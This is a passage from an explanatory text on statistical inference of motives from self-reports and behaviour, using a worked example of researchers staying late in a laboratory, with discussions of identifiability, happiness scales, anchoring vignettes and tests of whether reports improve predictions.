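A supervisor who understands this should be only 69% sure of her motive after hearing "the project", but 97% sure after hearing "the company", because the wish to look good makes the flattering answer weaker evidence and the unflattering one stronger. These figures assume that the supervisor knows $v$, how much she cares about the impression. If $v$ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, "the project" raises the probability that she comes for the project to 77% and the probability that she is trying to impress from 50% to 59%, since either could explain the answer.

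*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes how a listener who knows either the truth or the speaker's goals can more easily infer the other from her words. A supervisor who had already learned from the researcher's behaviour why she stays could therefore use her answers to estimate $v$.

Yoon and colleagues tested their model with 202 people online. Participants read about Ann, whose friend Bob had asked what she thought of his poem. They knew how good Ann thought it was and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both, and chose her most likely reply from eight, ranging from "It was terrible" to "It was amazing". When the poem was bad and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, people favoured indirect replies such as "It wasn't terrible". Only the model with all three goals (being informative, being kind and giving an impression)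 reproduced this preference. It explained 97% of the variance in replies, and the data were at least 50,000 times more likely under it than under the next best model. The estimated weight on giving an impression was high in every condition, from 0.44 to 0.62, though nobody had told participants that Ann cared about her image.

The poem experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about unflattering answers. In the model, a speaker who wants to seem informative is harsher than one who simply is informative, because a harsh remark can't be mistaken for kindness. A researcher who wants to seem candid might similarly exaggerate how much she stays for the company. If her supervisor values candour more than dedication, admitting this could make her look good, and the admission would then be weaker evidence than the 97% suggests.

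Participants in this experiment chose words for an imaginary speaker, and Ann always knew what she thought of the poem. The researcher may not know why she stays. To allow for this, let $m$ be the motive she believes she has:

$$P(r \mid w, b) = \sum_m P(r \mid m)\,P(m \mid w, b).$$

Suppose her belief is right 80% of the time, whichever motive she has, and she still wants to impress. The supervisor's confidence in the answer "the project" falls from 69% to 61%, and in "the company" from 97% to 78%. The admission was so convincing because hardly anyone who came for the project would make it. Now some do by mistake, so confidence in it falls more. Letting a random half of the staff answer anonymously would help the department estimate how much people adjust their answers for the supervisor. It would not show how often they are wrong about themselves, because anonymity doesn't change what they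 believe about their motives.

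## When reports identify motives

The reporting models so far have used assumed percentages. A department might hope to learn the real ones by surveying its researchers. Suppose every researcher there is one of two types from the late-evening example, either curious, with weights (2, 0, 0), or social, with weights (0, 2, 0). Both types stay late on 73% of ordinary evenings. The department asks everyone whether they stay late more out of curiosity or for company, and 70% say "curiosity".

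Let $p$ be the share of people who are curious, $a_c$ the share of curious people who say "curiosity", and $a_s$ the share of social people who say it. The survey then tells the department that

$$p\,a_c + (1-p)\,a_s = 0.70.$$

This is one equation with three unknowns, and very different populations satisfy it.

| Share who are curious | Curious people who say "curiosity" | Social people who say "curiosity" | Chance that someone who says "curiosity" is curious |
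|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 40% | 85% | 60% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 30% | 80% | 0.09 |

In the first population, everyone tells the truth, so the answer identifies the motive. In the second, the answer raises the chance that someone is curious from 40% to 49%. In the third it leaves that chance unchanged, and in the fourth it lowers it. Any share of curious people from 0 to 100% fits the survey, since both types could say "curiosity" 70% of the time. Asking more people only makes the 70% estimate more precise, and observing people on ordinary evenings doesn't help because both types behave alike then.

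### Answers that add nothing

The third population could arise if people infer their motives from their own behavior. In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their attitudes from their behavior and its circumstances, especially when they have little inner evidence. They are then in much the same position as an outside observer. According to this theory, a researcher might notice that she often stays late beside a running experiment and conclude that she must be curious.

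If she bases this conclusion only on evenings that the analyst has also observed, her answer depends on her motives only through behaviour the analyst already knows. In the notation of the reporting model, $P(r \mid w, b) = P(r \mid b)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w \mid b, r) = P(w \mid b)\,\frac{P(r \mid w, b)}{P(r \mid b)} = P(w \mid b).$$

The answer therefore adds nothing, even if it is sincere and correct. The justifications a language model wrote for other people's image choices had the same defect.

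A person usually remembers far more of her behaviour than the analyst has seen. Suppose the researcher recalls three evenings when her colleagues were away, and says "curiosity" if she stayed on at least two of them. A curious person would give this answer 82% of the time and a social person 18%. Her answer is then quite informative, even though she may have no insight into her motives beyond what she remembers doing. Self-perception theory is a problem for preference learning only when the person and the analyst have the same evidence.

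The observer test is related to this result but doesn't settle whether reports are worth collecting. If answers add nothing to the choices, nobody can infer motives better from the answers than a perfect observer could from the choices. Real observers are not perfect, and the participants studied by Morris and colleagues did better than their observers even though the choices alone were enough to estimate the weights. For preference learning, the relevant comparison is between reports and the best inference from behaviour, which is often much better than a person's guess.

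### Three quantities and five unknowns

To learn more, the department could record who stays on an evening when colleagues are away and match this with each person's survey answer. There are four combinations of staying or leaving and saying "curiosity" or "company". Their shares must add up to 1, so the data contain three free quantities. But there are five unknowns: the share of curious people, each type's chance of staying, and each type's chance of saying "curiosity". This count assumes that, within each type, those who stay and those who leave are equally likely to say "curiosity". Without that assumption, there are seven unknowns.

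The behaviour model can supply two of the five. In the late-evening example, curious people stay 73.1% of the time when colleagues are away and social people 26.9%. Suppose that on such an evening 45.4% of the department stay, and that 34.5% both stay and had said "curiosity" in the survey. The overall rate of staying gives the share of curious people:

$$0.731p + 0.269(1-p) = 0.454, \qquad p = 0.40.$$

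Now let $u$ be the share of the whole department who are curious and say so. Since 70% say "curiosity", the other $0.70-u$ must be social people, and

$$0.731u + 0.269(0.70-u) = 0.345, \qquad u = 0.34.$$

So 85% of curious people (0.34/0.40) say "curiosity", as do 60% of social people (0.36/0.60). The department's population is the second one in the table. If everyone had told the truth, 59.2% would have stayed.

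This calibration depends on the behaviour model. If the quiet laboratory appeals to social people and 35% of them stay, the same data imply that only 27% of the department are curious and that 97% of these say so. It is also better to run the survey on an ordinary day, because someone who has just spent an evening alone in the laboratory can hardly say that she stayed for the company.

Once the department has observed someone on many evenings without colleagues, it no longer needs her answer. The reporting model is more useful for people whom nobody can observe in this way. Suppose that colleagues are always around in a second department, where 75% say "curiosity". If the reporting rates are the same there, the share of curious people is

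$$p = \frac{0.75-a_s}{a_c-a_s} = \frac{0.75-0.60}{0.85-0.60} = 60\%.$$

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It magnifies errors when the two types answer similarly. If $a_c - a_s$ is 0.25, an error of 2 points in the 75% becomes an error of 8 points in $p$. The reporting rates may also differ between the two departments. If the second has a stern director and 70% of its social people say "curiosity", only a third of its staff are curious, not 60%. How far a calibrated reporting model can be trusted therefore depends on the reasons for expecting its reporting rates to stay the same.

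### A third measurement

If the department has no trustworthy behaviour model, it can collect a third measurement, such as who comes to Friday drinks. Three yes-or-no measurements have eight possible combinations and so seven free quantities. There are also seven unknowns: the share of curious people and two rates for each measurement. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) proves that three measurements are generally enough to determine all seven unknowns, except for which group is which. The proof builds on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three-way tables. Two-way tables, such as the one for staying and saying "curiosity", have no unique solution.

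A calculation shows where the extra information comes from. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the differences between the two types in their chances of saying "curiosity", staying when colleagues are away and coming to drinks. If the measurements are independent within each type, any association between two of them across the department comes from mixing the types. The covariance of measurements $i$ and $j$ is

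$$C_{ij} = p(1-p)\,d_i d_j.$$

All three measurements together also have a joint third moment, the average product of their deviations from their means:

$$T = p(1-p)(1-2p)\,d_1 d_2 d_3.$$

The unknown differences cancel if we calculate

$$\frac{T^2}{C_{12}\,C_{13}\,C_{23}} = \frac{(1-2p)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

Suppose that 30% of curious people and 80% of social people come to drinks, and the other rates are as before. The ratio is then 1/6, and the solutions are $p = 0.4$ and $p = 0.6$. Both describe the same two groups with the names swapped. To tell which group is which, the department must know something about how the types behave, such as that curious people are more likely to stay when the laboratory is empty. This requires much less knowledge than the exact rate at which they stay, 73.1%.

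The result has exceptions. If the two types say "curiosity" equally often, then $d_1$ is 0, the ratio becomes 0/0 and the method fails. Allman and colleagues show that such exceptions form a set of measure zero, so rates drawn at random would almost never hit one exactly. But populations close to an exception are common. In the example, $T$ is about −0.0028, and with 1,000 people its sampling error would be about 0.0034. The department could determine $p$ in principle but would estimate it badly.

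The late-evening example originally included a third motive, progress towards a goal. A design fails if it has fewer free quantities than unknowns, but having enough doesn't guarantee that it works. Three types and four yes-or-no measurements give 15 free quantities and 14 unknowns. Allman and colleagues cite an example of this design, by the statistician Leo Goodman, in which the possible results vary in only 13 independent ways, so infinitely many sets of rates fit the same data. By their theorem, three types generally need no more than five yes-or-no measurements, or three measurements with three possible results each, such as questions that let people choose between curiosity, company and the project.

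The theorem also requires the analyst to know the number of types. People in a real department will have many mixtures of motives, and forcing them into two groups could produce a neat solution that fits none of them well. A hybrid choice model avoids fixed types but relies on the same kind of independence.

### When self-image affects both

People's self-image can violate this independence. Suppose that half of the curious people and half of the social people think of themselves as devoted scientists. They are 33 percentage points more likely than others of their type to stay when colleagues are away, because devoted scientists work late, and 33 points more likely to say "curiosity", because that answer fits their self-image. Overall, each type says "curiosity" 70% of the time, so the answer gives no information about whether someone is curious or social.

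If 40% of the department are curious, the data will look the same as before, with 70% saying "curiosity", 45.4% staying and 34.5% doing both. Assuming independence, the analyst would again conclude that 85% of curious people and 60% of social people say "curiosity". But the association between saying "curiosity" and staying, which seemed to show that answers reflect motives, would come entirely from self-image.

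The wish to live up to a self-image is itself a motive, but it is missing from the model, so its effect is wrongly attributed to curiosity. The same kind of omission biased the hybrid choice models in Budziński and Czajkowski's simulations.

Ordinary evenings can reveal the problem, even though both types stay 73% of the time on them. Because the types behave alike, people who say "curiosity" should stay no more often than people who say "company" if the independence assumption is right. If self-image raises the chance of staying by 33 points on ordinary evenings too, people who say "curiosity" will stay 77% of the time and people who say "company" 64%. This check would miss an effect of self-image that occurs only when the laboratory is empty, perhaps because someone is proud of being the last to leave.

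More measurements allow a more general check. With two types and four yes-or-no measurements, the data supply 15 free quantities and the model has nine unknowns, so the model can fail to fit. With three measurements, the two counts are equal. But a good fit doesn't show that the two groups differ in motive. If self-image were the only thing connecting the measurements, the method would correctly separate people who see themselves as devoted scientists from those who don't, and the analyst might mislabel the groups "curious" and "social". Measurements that don't depend on self-image, such as whether people return to an experiment that nobody will hear about, make this mistake less likely.

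### Bounds instead of an estimate

If the department can't arrange a separating situation or find suitable extra measurements, it can still work out a range. Suppose it is confident that at least 80% of curious people say "curiosity" and at most 30% of social people do. Solving the survey equation for the share of curious people gives

$$p = \frac{0.70 - a_s}{a_c - a_s}.$$

Within the permitted values, the share of people who are curious is smallest when all curious people and 30% of social people say "curiosity", which gives 0.40/0.70, or 57%. It is largest when 80% of curious people and no social people say it, which gives 0.70/0.80, or 88%. Under the same limits, someone who says "curiosity" has at least an 82% probability of being curious. For someone who says "company", that probability could be anything from 0 to 58%, so "curiosity" is a much more useful answer for inferring motive.

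If the department makes only the weaker assumption that curious people are more likely than social people to say "curiosity", the answer is still evidence of curiosity, but the share of curious people could be almost anything.

Predictions made from bounds are also ranges. If 57–88% of the department is curious, between 53% and 67% would stay on an evening without colleagues. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest a way to act when the evidence leaves several possibilities open. They treat each piece of feedback, such as a demonstration or a comparison, as a constraint that rules out some reward functions. They then choose the action whose worst possible loss under the remaining functions is smallest, and calculate how large that loss could be. Most existing methods instead pick one of the remaining functions arbitrarily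 and act as if it were the true one.

For the department, this means predicting 60%, the middle of the range, which can be wrong by at most 7 points. Without the survey, the share who stay could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and the best guess of 50% could be wrong by 23 points. The survey reduces the largest possible error by more than two thirds without identifying the share of curious people. If an error of up to 7 points is acceptable for deciding how many rooms to heat, the department doesn't need to investigate further.

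These guarantees hold only if the bounds are right. In the population where 60% of social people say "curiosity", the true share of curious people is 40%, which is outside the range. One evening without colleagues would reveal the mistake, because 45.4% would stay instead of the predicted 53–67%. Bounds based on how often people ought to tell the truth are especially risky, because people can be sincere and still wrong, as the San Marcos residents were about which message influenced them.

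### The same problem in happiness research

Happiness researchers have argued for years about what they can learn from people's answers without knowing how people produce them. The General Social Survey, a large American survey, asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. To compare the average happiness of two groups, researchers must assume how much happier a "very happy" person is than a "pretty happy" one, and how happiness varies among people who give the same answer.

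Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show that these assumptions can determine which group comes out ahead. Suppose that happiness follows a normal distribution in both groups, with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1 in group A, and a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.2 in group B. Group A is happier on average. But the answers reveal only the order of people's happiness, so we could equally measure it as $e^{ch}$ instead of $h$, where $c$ is any positive number. A group's average is then

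$$e^{c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are its original mean and variance. The two averages are equal when $c$ is 1, and group B is ahead for any larger $c$, although nobody has changed an answer. When the standard deviation is 1, a $c$ of 1.29 makes happiness about as skewed as American incomes. Only if the variances are exactly equal does the order survive every such change. Bond and Lang reversed nine well-known findings with transformations they consider plausible.

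This calculation assumes common reporting, meaning that both groups use the categories in the same way. The paper's appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (Bond and Lang, 2018), explains why a three-point scale can't test that assumption. With three categories, each group has only two free proportions, and estimating its mean and variance uses both. If men report more happiness than women, they may be happier or may have lower standards for calling themselves happy. A fourth category adds a proportion, which can be used to test whether the groups place the highest threshold in the same position. Assuming a distribution from the normal family, Bond and Lang rejected common reporting in every case they tested.

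When people rate their motives, they use the scale differently from one another. Also, someone who rates company as 6 out of 7 and curiosity as 3 doesn't necessarily give company twice the weight.

### How much do the unknown scales matter?

Some economists accept Bond and Lang's mathematics but doubt that the reversals are realistic. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, argue that reversals would require people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, and that the evidence suggests people use it roughly linearly. In German data, Kaiser and Vendrik found reversals impossible or implausible for many demographic variables.

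In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) measured how unequal the steps of a scale must be to overturn a result. Their measure is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. For example, suppose two teams rate how much company matters to them as "not at all", "somewhat" or "a lot", scored 0, 0.5 and 1. Everyone in the first team says "somewhat". In the second, 45% say "not at all" and 55% say "a lot", so its average is higher, at 0.55 against 0.5. If "somewhat" should really be scored 0.6, the first team has the higher average. The measure for this uneven scale is 0.2.

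Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people in several ways how they use scales and found only mild departures from equal steps. They then reproduced 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 25% changed sign under some transformation of the scale that they considered plausible, and about 60% did under some transformation that only had to preserve the order of the answers. But of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1% level, roughly 95% stayed significant at the 5% level whatever the spacing between answers.

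This is fairly reassuring for comparing whether people in one group tend to be happier than those in another, but less so for preference learning, because the relative sizes of effects were much more fragile than their signs. Estimates of how much income would make up for unemployment varied substantially even under plausible transformations. Motive weights are useful because they describe trade-offs, such as how much progress on the project would make up for an evening without company. Ratings may therefore show reliably that company matters without showing how much it matters compared with the project.

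Researchers can also rely less on the scale by comparing medians instead of averages, as in work that Kaiser and Lepinteur point to. Stretching or compressing the scale changes the median person's score but not which group has the higher median. This helps only with unequal steps between points on the scale, since a group that uses the scale more generously will still appear to have a higher median.

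Other researchers have added a measurement: how long people take to answer. People usually decide faster when they feel strongly, so a quick "yes" suggests more happiness than a slow one. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, work out what this reveals. Let $G$ be the distribution of the hidden quantity, with negative values leading to "no", and let $\tau$ be the assumed function that turns the strength of feeling into a response time. The share of people who answer "no" within a time $t$ is

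$$G\big(-\tau^{-1}(t)\big).$$

The data therefore identify only a combination of the distribution and the timing function. An analyst who knew $\tau$ exactly could recover the whole distribution. If she knows only that stronger feelings lead to faster answers, she can recover just the properties of the distribution that don't depend on the exact form of $\tau$. As with the evening without colleagues, she needs outside knowledge of one part of the model to learn about the other.

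Benkert and colleagues checked one application directly. They predicted people's preferences from choices distorted by two different ways of presenting the options, then compared their predictions with choices under a neutral presentation. The predictions were very accurate. The same method might show how strongly someone who says "curiosity" is inclined towards that answer. But she may also hesitate because the question is confusing or the honest answer is embarrassing, and a fast answer can reflect a firm but mistaken belief about her motives.

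### Rating other people on the same scale

Anchoring vignettes address differences in the standards people use to rate themselves. Gary King and three colleagues introduced them in 2004, according to *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007). Respondents rate themselves and then one or more imaginary people from short descriptions. A vignette for the laboratory might read: "Maria usually stays late when her friends are in, and goes home when they are away." Suppose two researchers each rate the importance of company to themselves as 5 out of 7, but one gives Maria a 6 and the other gives her a 4. Relative to Maria, company matters less to the first researcher than to the second.

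In the simplest version, a self-rating is the sum of the true level $A$ and the person's own way of using the scale, $D$. If the vignette measures $D$, subtracting it leaves $A$. The guide *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009) states two assumptions that this requires. Under response consistency, people apply the same standards to themselves as to the imaginary person. Under vignette equivalence, everyone understands the description as showing the same level of whatever the question is about. If people use one standard $D_{\text{self}}$ for themselves and another $D_{\text{vig}}$ for the vignette, the correction gives

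$$A + D_{\text{self}} - D_{\text{vig}}.$$

The correction still helps if the difference between the two standards is smaller than the original distortion. This should usually be true, according to the guide, because the same person gives both ratings. In the guide's example, which compares eyesight in China and Slovakia, Slovakian respondents did considerably better than Chinese respondents on an eye-chart test, but the self-ratings indicated the opposite. After correction with vignettes, the self-ratings agreed with the eye-chart results.

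Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, point out that many vignettes in use had never been formally tested against these assumptions. *Slipping anchor?* proposes tests of both. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, used long interviews to examine whether people use scales linearly, in the same way as each other, and in the same way over time. As the title indicates, they interpret the results as evidence against taking the scales at face value. Kaiser also worked on the more reassuring statistical studies.

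Response consistency is doubtful for motives that people judge differently in themselves and in others, as Pronin, Berger and Molouki found they do with conformity. A researcher may say that Maria comes for the company but deny that she herself does, even though she behaves the same way. If she judged Maria by her behaviour and herself by her own thoughts, subtracting one rating from the other would not correct her answer.

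Vignettes also correct only how people express their beliefs about themselves. If the researcher wrongly believes that curiosity keeps her in the laboratory, rating Maria won't correct that belief. Because the eye chart measured eyesight without relying on anyone's opinion, it showed that the correction worked. The closest equivalent for the researcher's motives is to see whether she stays in the laboratory on an evening when her colleagues are away.

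### Checking before collecting the data

Before running its survey, the department could have found that it would not identify motives by calculating what people would say and do in two hypothetical populations, one with 70% curious people and one with 40%. In both, 73% of people would stay on ordinary evenings and 70% would say "curiosity", so no number of answers could distinguish them. On an added evening without colleagues, 59.2% of the first population would stay, compared with 45.4% of the second.

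The same calculation helps the department choose a sample size. With 200 people and one such evening, the standard error in the share who stay is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these two populations apart. Measuring the reporting model takes more data. If curious people are 25 points more likely than social people to say "curiosity", the department needs roughly 850 people to estimate that difference with a standard error of 7 points. Observing each person on several evenings without colleagues would reduce the number of people needed.

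Doing this early matters because some measurements can't be added later. The department can't find out how its researchers would have behaved without colleagues last winter if the colleagues were always there, and once it has announced the survey's purpose, people may answer differently. If an evening without colleagues is impractical, the department can decide in advance which bounds it would accept, calculate the widest range they could produce, and drop the survey if every value in that range would lead to the same decision.

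## Testing whether the reports improved the inference

The department can't look up its researchers' true motives, so after surveying them and fitting a model, it has to test the model indirectly. Of the six tests below, it makes sense to start with those that need only a computer, because a method that fails them isn't worth testing in the laboratory.

### Recovering known motives

The department can simulate the evenings and answers of invented researchers whose motives it has chosen, then check whether its method recovers those motives. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for psychologists, recommends this for any model of behaviour. The recovered weights on each motive should closely follow the true ones, without a consistent error in one direction. If the true weights are unrelated but the recovered ones are correlated, the method is attributing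 some of one motive's effect to another. With data from ordinary evenings, it would overestimate curiosity whenever it underestimated the desire for company.

Simulation can also test how well a method distinguishes between models. In an example from the guide, simulated players chose repeatedly between two options, each following one of five models, and a standard criterion was then used to select the best-fitting model for each player. This correctly identified every player who chose at random, but only 30% of those who followed the most complex model. When the random model was selected, it was the correct one only 54% of the time, compared with 97% for the complex model. Similarly, if the department's method indicates that everyone answers truthfully, the department needs to know how often it would give the same result for people who don't.

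According to the guide, successful recovery is a best case, since real people are more complicated than any model. In the noisy reading of the department's survey, 40% of researchers are curious, and 85% of curious people and 60% of social people say "curiosity". If the department simulates this population, a method based on the same reporting rates will recover the 40%, but one that treats the answers as literally true will give an estimate of 70%. The simulations should therefore include reporting models that differ from the one the method is based on. These simulations show how large the error would be, but not which model real people follow.

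### Comparing with behaviour alone

The next test is to fit one model with the answers and another without them, then compare how well they predict choices left out of the fitting. Comparing them on the choices used for fitting would favour the model with more parameters, even if the answers were uninformative.

Let $b$ be a person's recorded behaviour, $r$ her report and $b'$ a new choice. If both models have the right probabilities, the average gain from the report is

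$$I(b'; r \mid b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 P(b' \mid b, r) - \log_2 P(b' \mid b)\big].$$

This quantity is called conditional mutual information and is measured in bits. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) uses it to measure how much information a written reason adds about which of two responses is preferred, beyond what the responses themselves reveal. In its experiments, irrelevant reasons made learning harder, so adding reports can also make predictions worse.

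When a researcher's colleagues are away for the evening, whether she stays late is about as uncertain as a coin toss, or one bit. If everyone answers truthfully, her answer reduces this uncertainty by 0.14 bits. Under the noisy reading, it reduces it by only 0.01 bits. On ordinary evenings, both types behave alike, so her answer doesn't reduce the uncertainty in either case. If the department tests its model only on ordinary evenings, it may therefore discard answers that would have been useful on other evenings.

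### Observers' guesses and shuffled answers

Even if the answers improve the predictions, the behaviour may already have contained the same information. For example, the department's model may include how often a researcher stays late but not that she always leaves with the same two friends. To check this, an observer can study each researcher's record and guess her answer. The department then estimates the error rates of the guesses separately and uses the guesses in place of the answers. If the guesses work just as well, a better behaviour model could probably replace the survey. When Morris and colleagues compared people with observers on choices of homes and films, the people's own accounts were more accurate.

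The department can also randomly shuffle the answers among researchers, refit the model, and repeat this several hundred times. Shuffling keeps the overall share who say "curiosity" and the number of parameters the same, but breaks the link between person and answer. If the real answers predict no better than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that they contain information about individuals. Shuffling within teams is best, because otherwise the real answers may predict better only because they reveal which team someone belongs to.

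Researchers have run similar tests on AI systems. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes a system that matches written reasons to claims, with eight possibilities in simulated data. When each reason came with a random claim, accuracy fell to between 8% and 17%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, so the system depended on the content of the reasons. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave language models solved examples with explanations, then swapped the explanations between examples. The models' performance partly held up, so apparently only some of the benefit came from explanations matching their examples.

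Shuffling the reasons only after fitting the model, as in the test with eight possibilities, shows how much the model relies on them, but not whether a model without them would have done as well. The department should therefore fit its model again after every shuffle.

### Changing the reporting assumptions

The department should also repeat the analysis with every reporting model it considers plausible. Taking the answers literally predicts that 59% of researchers will stay when their colleagues are away. If 90% of curious people and 40% of social people say "curiosity", then 60% are curious and the prediction is 55%. The noisy reading predicts 45%. If curious people are reluctant to say so, and only 30% of them say "curiosity" compared with 80% of social people, the prediction falls to 36%.

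All four predictions are above a third, so a department that will keep the canteen open if at least a third of its staff stay doesn't need to choose between the predictions. If it needs half its staff to stay, it has to find out more about how people answer. Agreement between the predictions is reassuring only if their assumptions cover the realistic possibilities, and these four all rely on the same behaviour model.

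### Predicting an evening kept out of the fitting

Good predictions of familiar behaviour don't establish motives. Many sets of weights fit ordinary evenings equally well, and so does a model without motives that predicts people will carry on as before. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* describes how Palminteri and colleagues simulated a learner for whom the better of two options eventually became the worse one. A model that only repeated recent choices fitted the learner's behaviour better than one that responded to rewards, because the learner often repeated its choices too. But the repeating model did not use rewards, so it could not reproduce the learner's switch to the other option.

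The most informative test is therefore to predict behaviour in a separating situation that wasn't used in the fitting. For the department, this could be an evening without colleagues. The 85% and 60% in the noisy reading must then come from another source, such as an earlier study of another department. The department should also write down its predictions beforehand.

Suppose 100 researchers each have one such evening, and 46 of them stay. The standard error is

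$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{100}} \approx 0.05,$$

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 56%. It includes the 45% predicted by the noisy reading but not the 59% predicted by the literal one. A total of 46 is about 35 times more probable under the noisy reading.

The department has to look separately at the 70 people who said "curiosity" and the 30 who said "company", because the total doesn't show whether the answers were informative. Suppose 35 of the 70 (50%) and 11 of the 30 (37%) stayed. The last column of the table shows how probable this result is compared with its probability under the noisy reading.

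| Explanation | Stay, said "curiosity" | Stay, said "company" | Stay, everyone | Relative probability of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are literally true | 73% | 27% | 59% | about 1/9,000 |
| Answers are noisy, 40% are curious | 49% | 36% | 45% | 1 |
| Answers carry no information, 40% are curious | 45% | 45% | 45% | about 1/2 |
| Answers are true, but curious people stay only 54% of the time | 54% | 27% | 46% | about 2/5 |

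The result is strong evidence against the literal reading if the assumed rates of staying are right. It hardly distinguishes the noisy reading from the possibility that the answers carry no information. People who said "curiosity" stayed 13 points more often than the others, with a standard error of 11 points. About one random shuffle in six would produce a difference at least as large in the same direction. The department would need roughly 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

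The last explanation in the table is also hard to rule out. Everyone may have told the truth, but curious people may often go home when nobody is there to help with the equipment. The test can't show whether the reporting model or the behaviour model is wrong. Even if the behaviour model is right, the interval of 36–56% fits any share of curious people from about 20% to 63%.

It can help to look at a different separating situation, such as an evening when colleagues are in but the experiments are down. In the original behaviour model, curious people stay 27% of the time in this situation and social people 73%. If 40% of the department are curious, 55% should stay. If everyone told the truth and 70% are curious, 41% should stay. Another 100 people would probably be enough to distinguish these two cases.

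All these calculations treat people's decisions as independent. If the 100 researchers were tested on the same evening and a storm kept some of them indoors, the real uncertainty would be greater than 5 points. Spreading the test over several evenings reduces this problem.

### When answers and behaviour share a bias

A researcher's answers can agree with her behaviour, even in a new situation, because both reflect her image of herself as a devoted scientist. The survey could also cause the agreement, if she stays because she has just told her department how curious she is. Questioning a random half of the researchers only after the evening would show whether the survey has this effect.

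Her self-image is harder to deal with, because she has it whether or not anyone asks. The department could let people follow their experiments from home and check whether she still stays late. She would no longer need to stay to see the result, which is the reason she gave, but she would still have a reason to stay if she wants to be the kind of scientist who does.

A shared bias is more likely when the "behaviour" is another answer on the same questionnaire, as it often is in marketing research.

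### Stated weights for cameras and laptops

Companies often want to know how much customers care about each feature of a product. In self-explicated preference measurement, they simply ask. A customer rates how desirable each version of a feature is, then says how important the feature is. If feature $j$ has importance $W_j$, with all the importances adding up to 100, and version $k$ has a desirability of $D_{jk}$ from 0 to 10, then that version contributes

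$$P_{jk} = \frac{W_j D_{jk}}{10}$$

to the value of the product. Resolution with an importance of 20 and a desirability of 6, for example, is worth 12 points. The method predicts that the customer will choose the product with the most points.

People can easily rate every feature as important. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, tried to prevent this by having people rank the features and then divide 100 points between two features at a time. A split of 75 to 25 means one feature matters three times as much as the other. A computer chose each pair to reduce the largest remaining uncertainty about the weights.

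Netzer and Srinivasan tested the method with 151 people, mostly students, and digital cameras that differed in 12 features. Each person ranked the four cameras in each of two sets, and the researchers measured how often each method predicted the top choice. They then randomly assigned people to answer the new method's questions or those of one of two established methods, adaptive conjoint analysis and the fast polyhedral method. Both established methods combine importance ratings with comparisons between partly described cameras. The researchers also made predictions from the importance ratings alone. A second study, with 189 people and laptops that differed in 14 features, added a version of the new method that had no ranking step and used a fixed set of pairs.

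| Method | Top camera predicted | Top laptop predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and adaptive pairs | 61% | 54% |
| Adaptive conjoint analysis | 40% | 46% |
| Fast polyhedral method | 44% | not tested |
| Importance ratings alone | 45% | not tested |
| Fixed pairs without ranking | not tested | 46% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The new method did significantly better than every alternative in the table, and how people were asked made more difference than how the answers were analysed. When the researchers estimated the weights with a method that pools information across people, the new method's lead over adaptive conjoint analysis remained large for cameras but was no longer significant for laptops (55% against 51%).

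Some of these predictions were of choices people had already made. People ranked the cameras before they answered any questions about weights, so the questions can't have influenced the rankings. But people may have adjusted their weights to fit the rankings they had already given. Netzer and Srinivasan think this effect was minimal, because a long series of desirability ratings came in between. For laptops, half the rankings came before the questions and half came after, and the new method did best on both halves.

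The researchers also tested one assumption about how people report their weights by raising each stated weight to a power $c$ and rescaling the results to add up to 100. A $c$ below 1 makes the weights more equal. For example, a $c$ of 0.75 changes weights of 60, 30 and 10 to 54, 32 and 14. The new method predicted camera choices best with a $c$ of 0.7 to 0.8, which suggests that people's answers somewhat exaggerated the differences. The researchers found this range using the same rankings they were predicting, so the improvement might not carry over to new rankings. But the main result didn't depend on this improvement, because the other methods did worse even with the best $c$ for each.

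These results show that stated weights help predict how a person ranks described products, and that better questions produce more useful weights. They don't show how much reports improve predictions made from choices alone, because every method used people's stated desirabilities. The study did test the reverse, and adding 21 comparisons between cameras to the importance ratings did not improve the predictions.

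The participants also didn't buy anything. Someone who likes to think of herself as thrifty can give price a high weight, rank the cheapest camera first, and then spend far more in a shop. Actual purchases would be a better test but, like the choices between homes, they wouldn't show why a feature matters to the buyer.

### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The method can't recover simulated motives | The motives always occur together, or there are too few data | Add a separating situation or collect more data |
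| Answers improve the fit but not new predictions | The model has too many parameters, or the new situations don't separate the motives | Simplify the model and test it where motives matter |
| Observers' guesses work as well as answers | The behaviour already contains the information | Improve the behaviour model, or ask about feelings and aims that observers can't see |
| Shuffled answers work as well as real ones | The answers say little about individuals, or the sample is too small | Reword the question or survey more people |
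| The conclusion changes with the reporting model | The data don't identify how people answer | Measure the reporting rates, or give a range |
| Predictions fail only in the separating situation | The motives are wrong, or the situation changed something else | Test a different separating situation |
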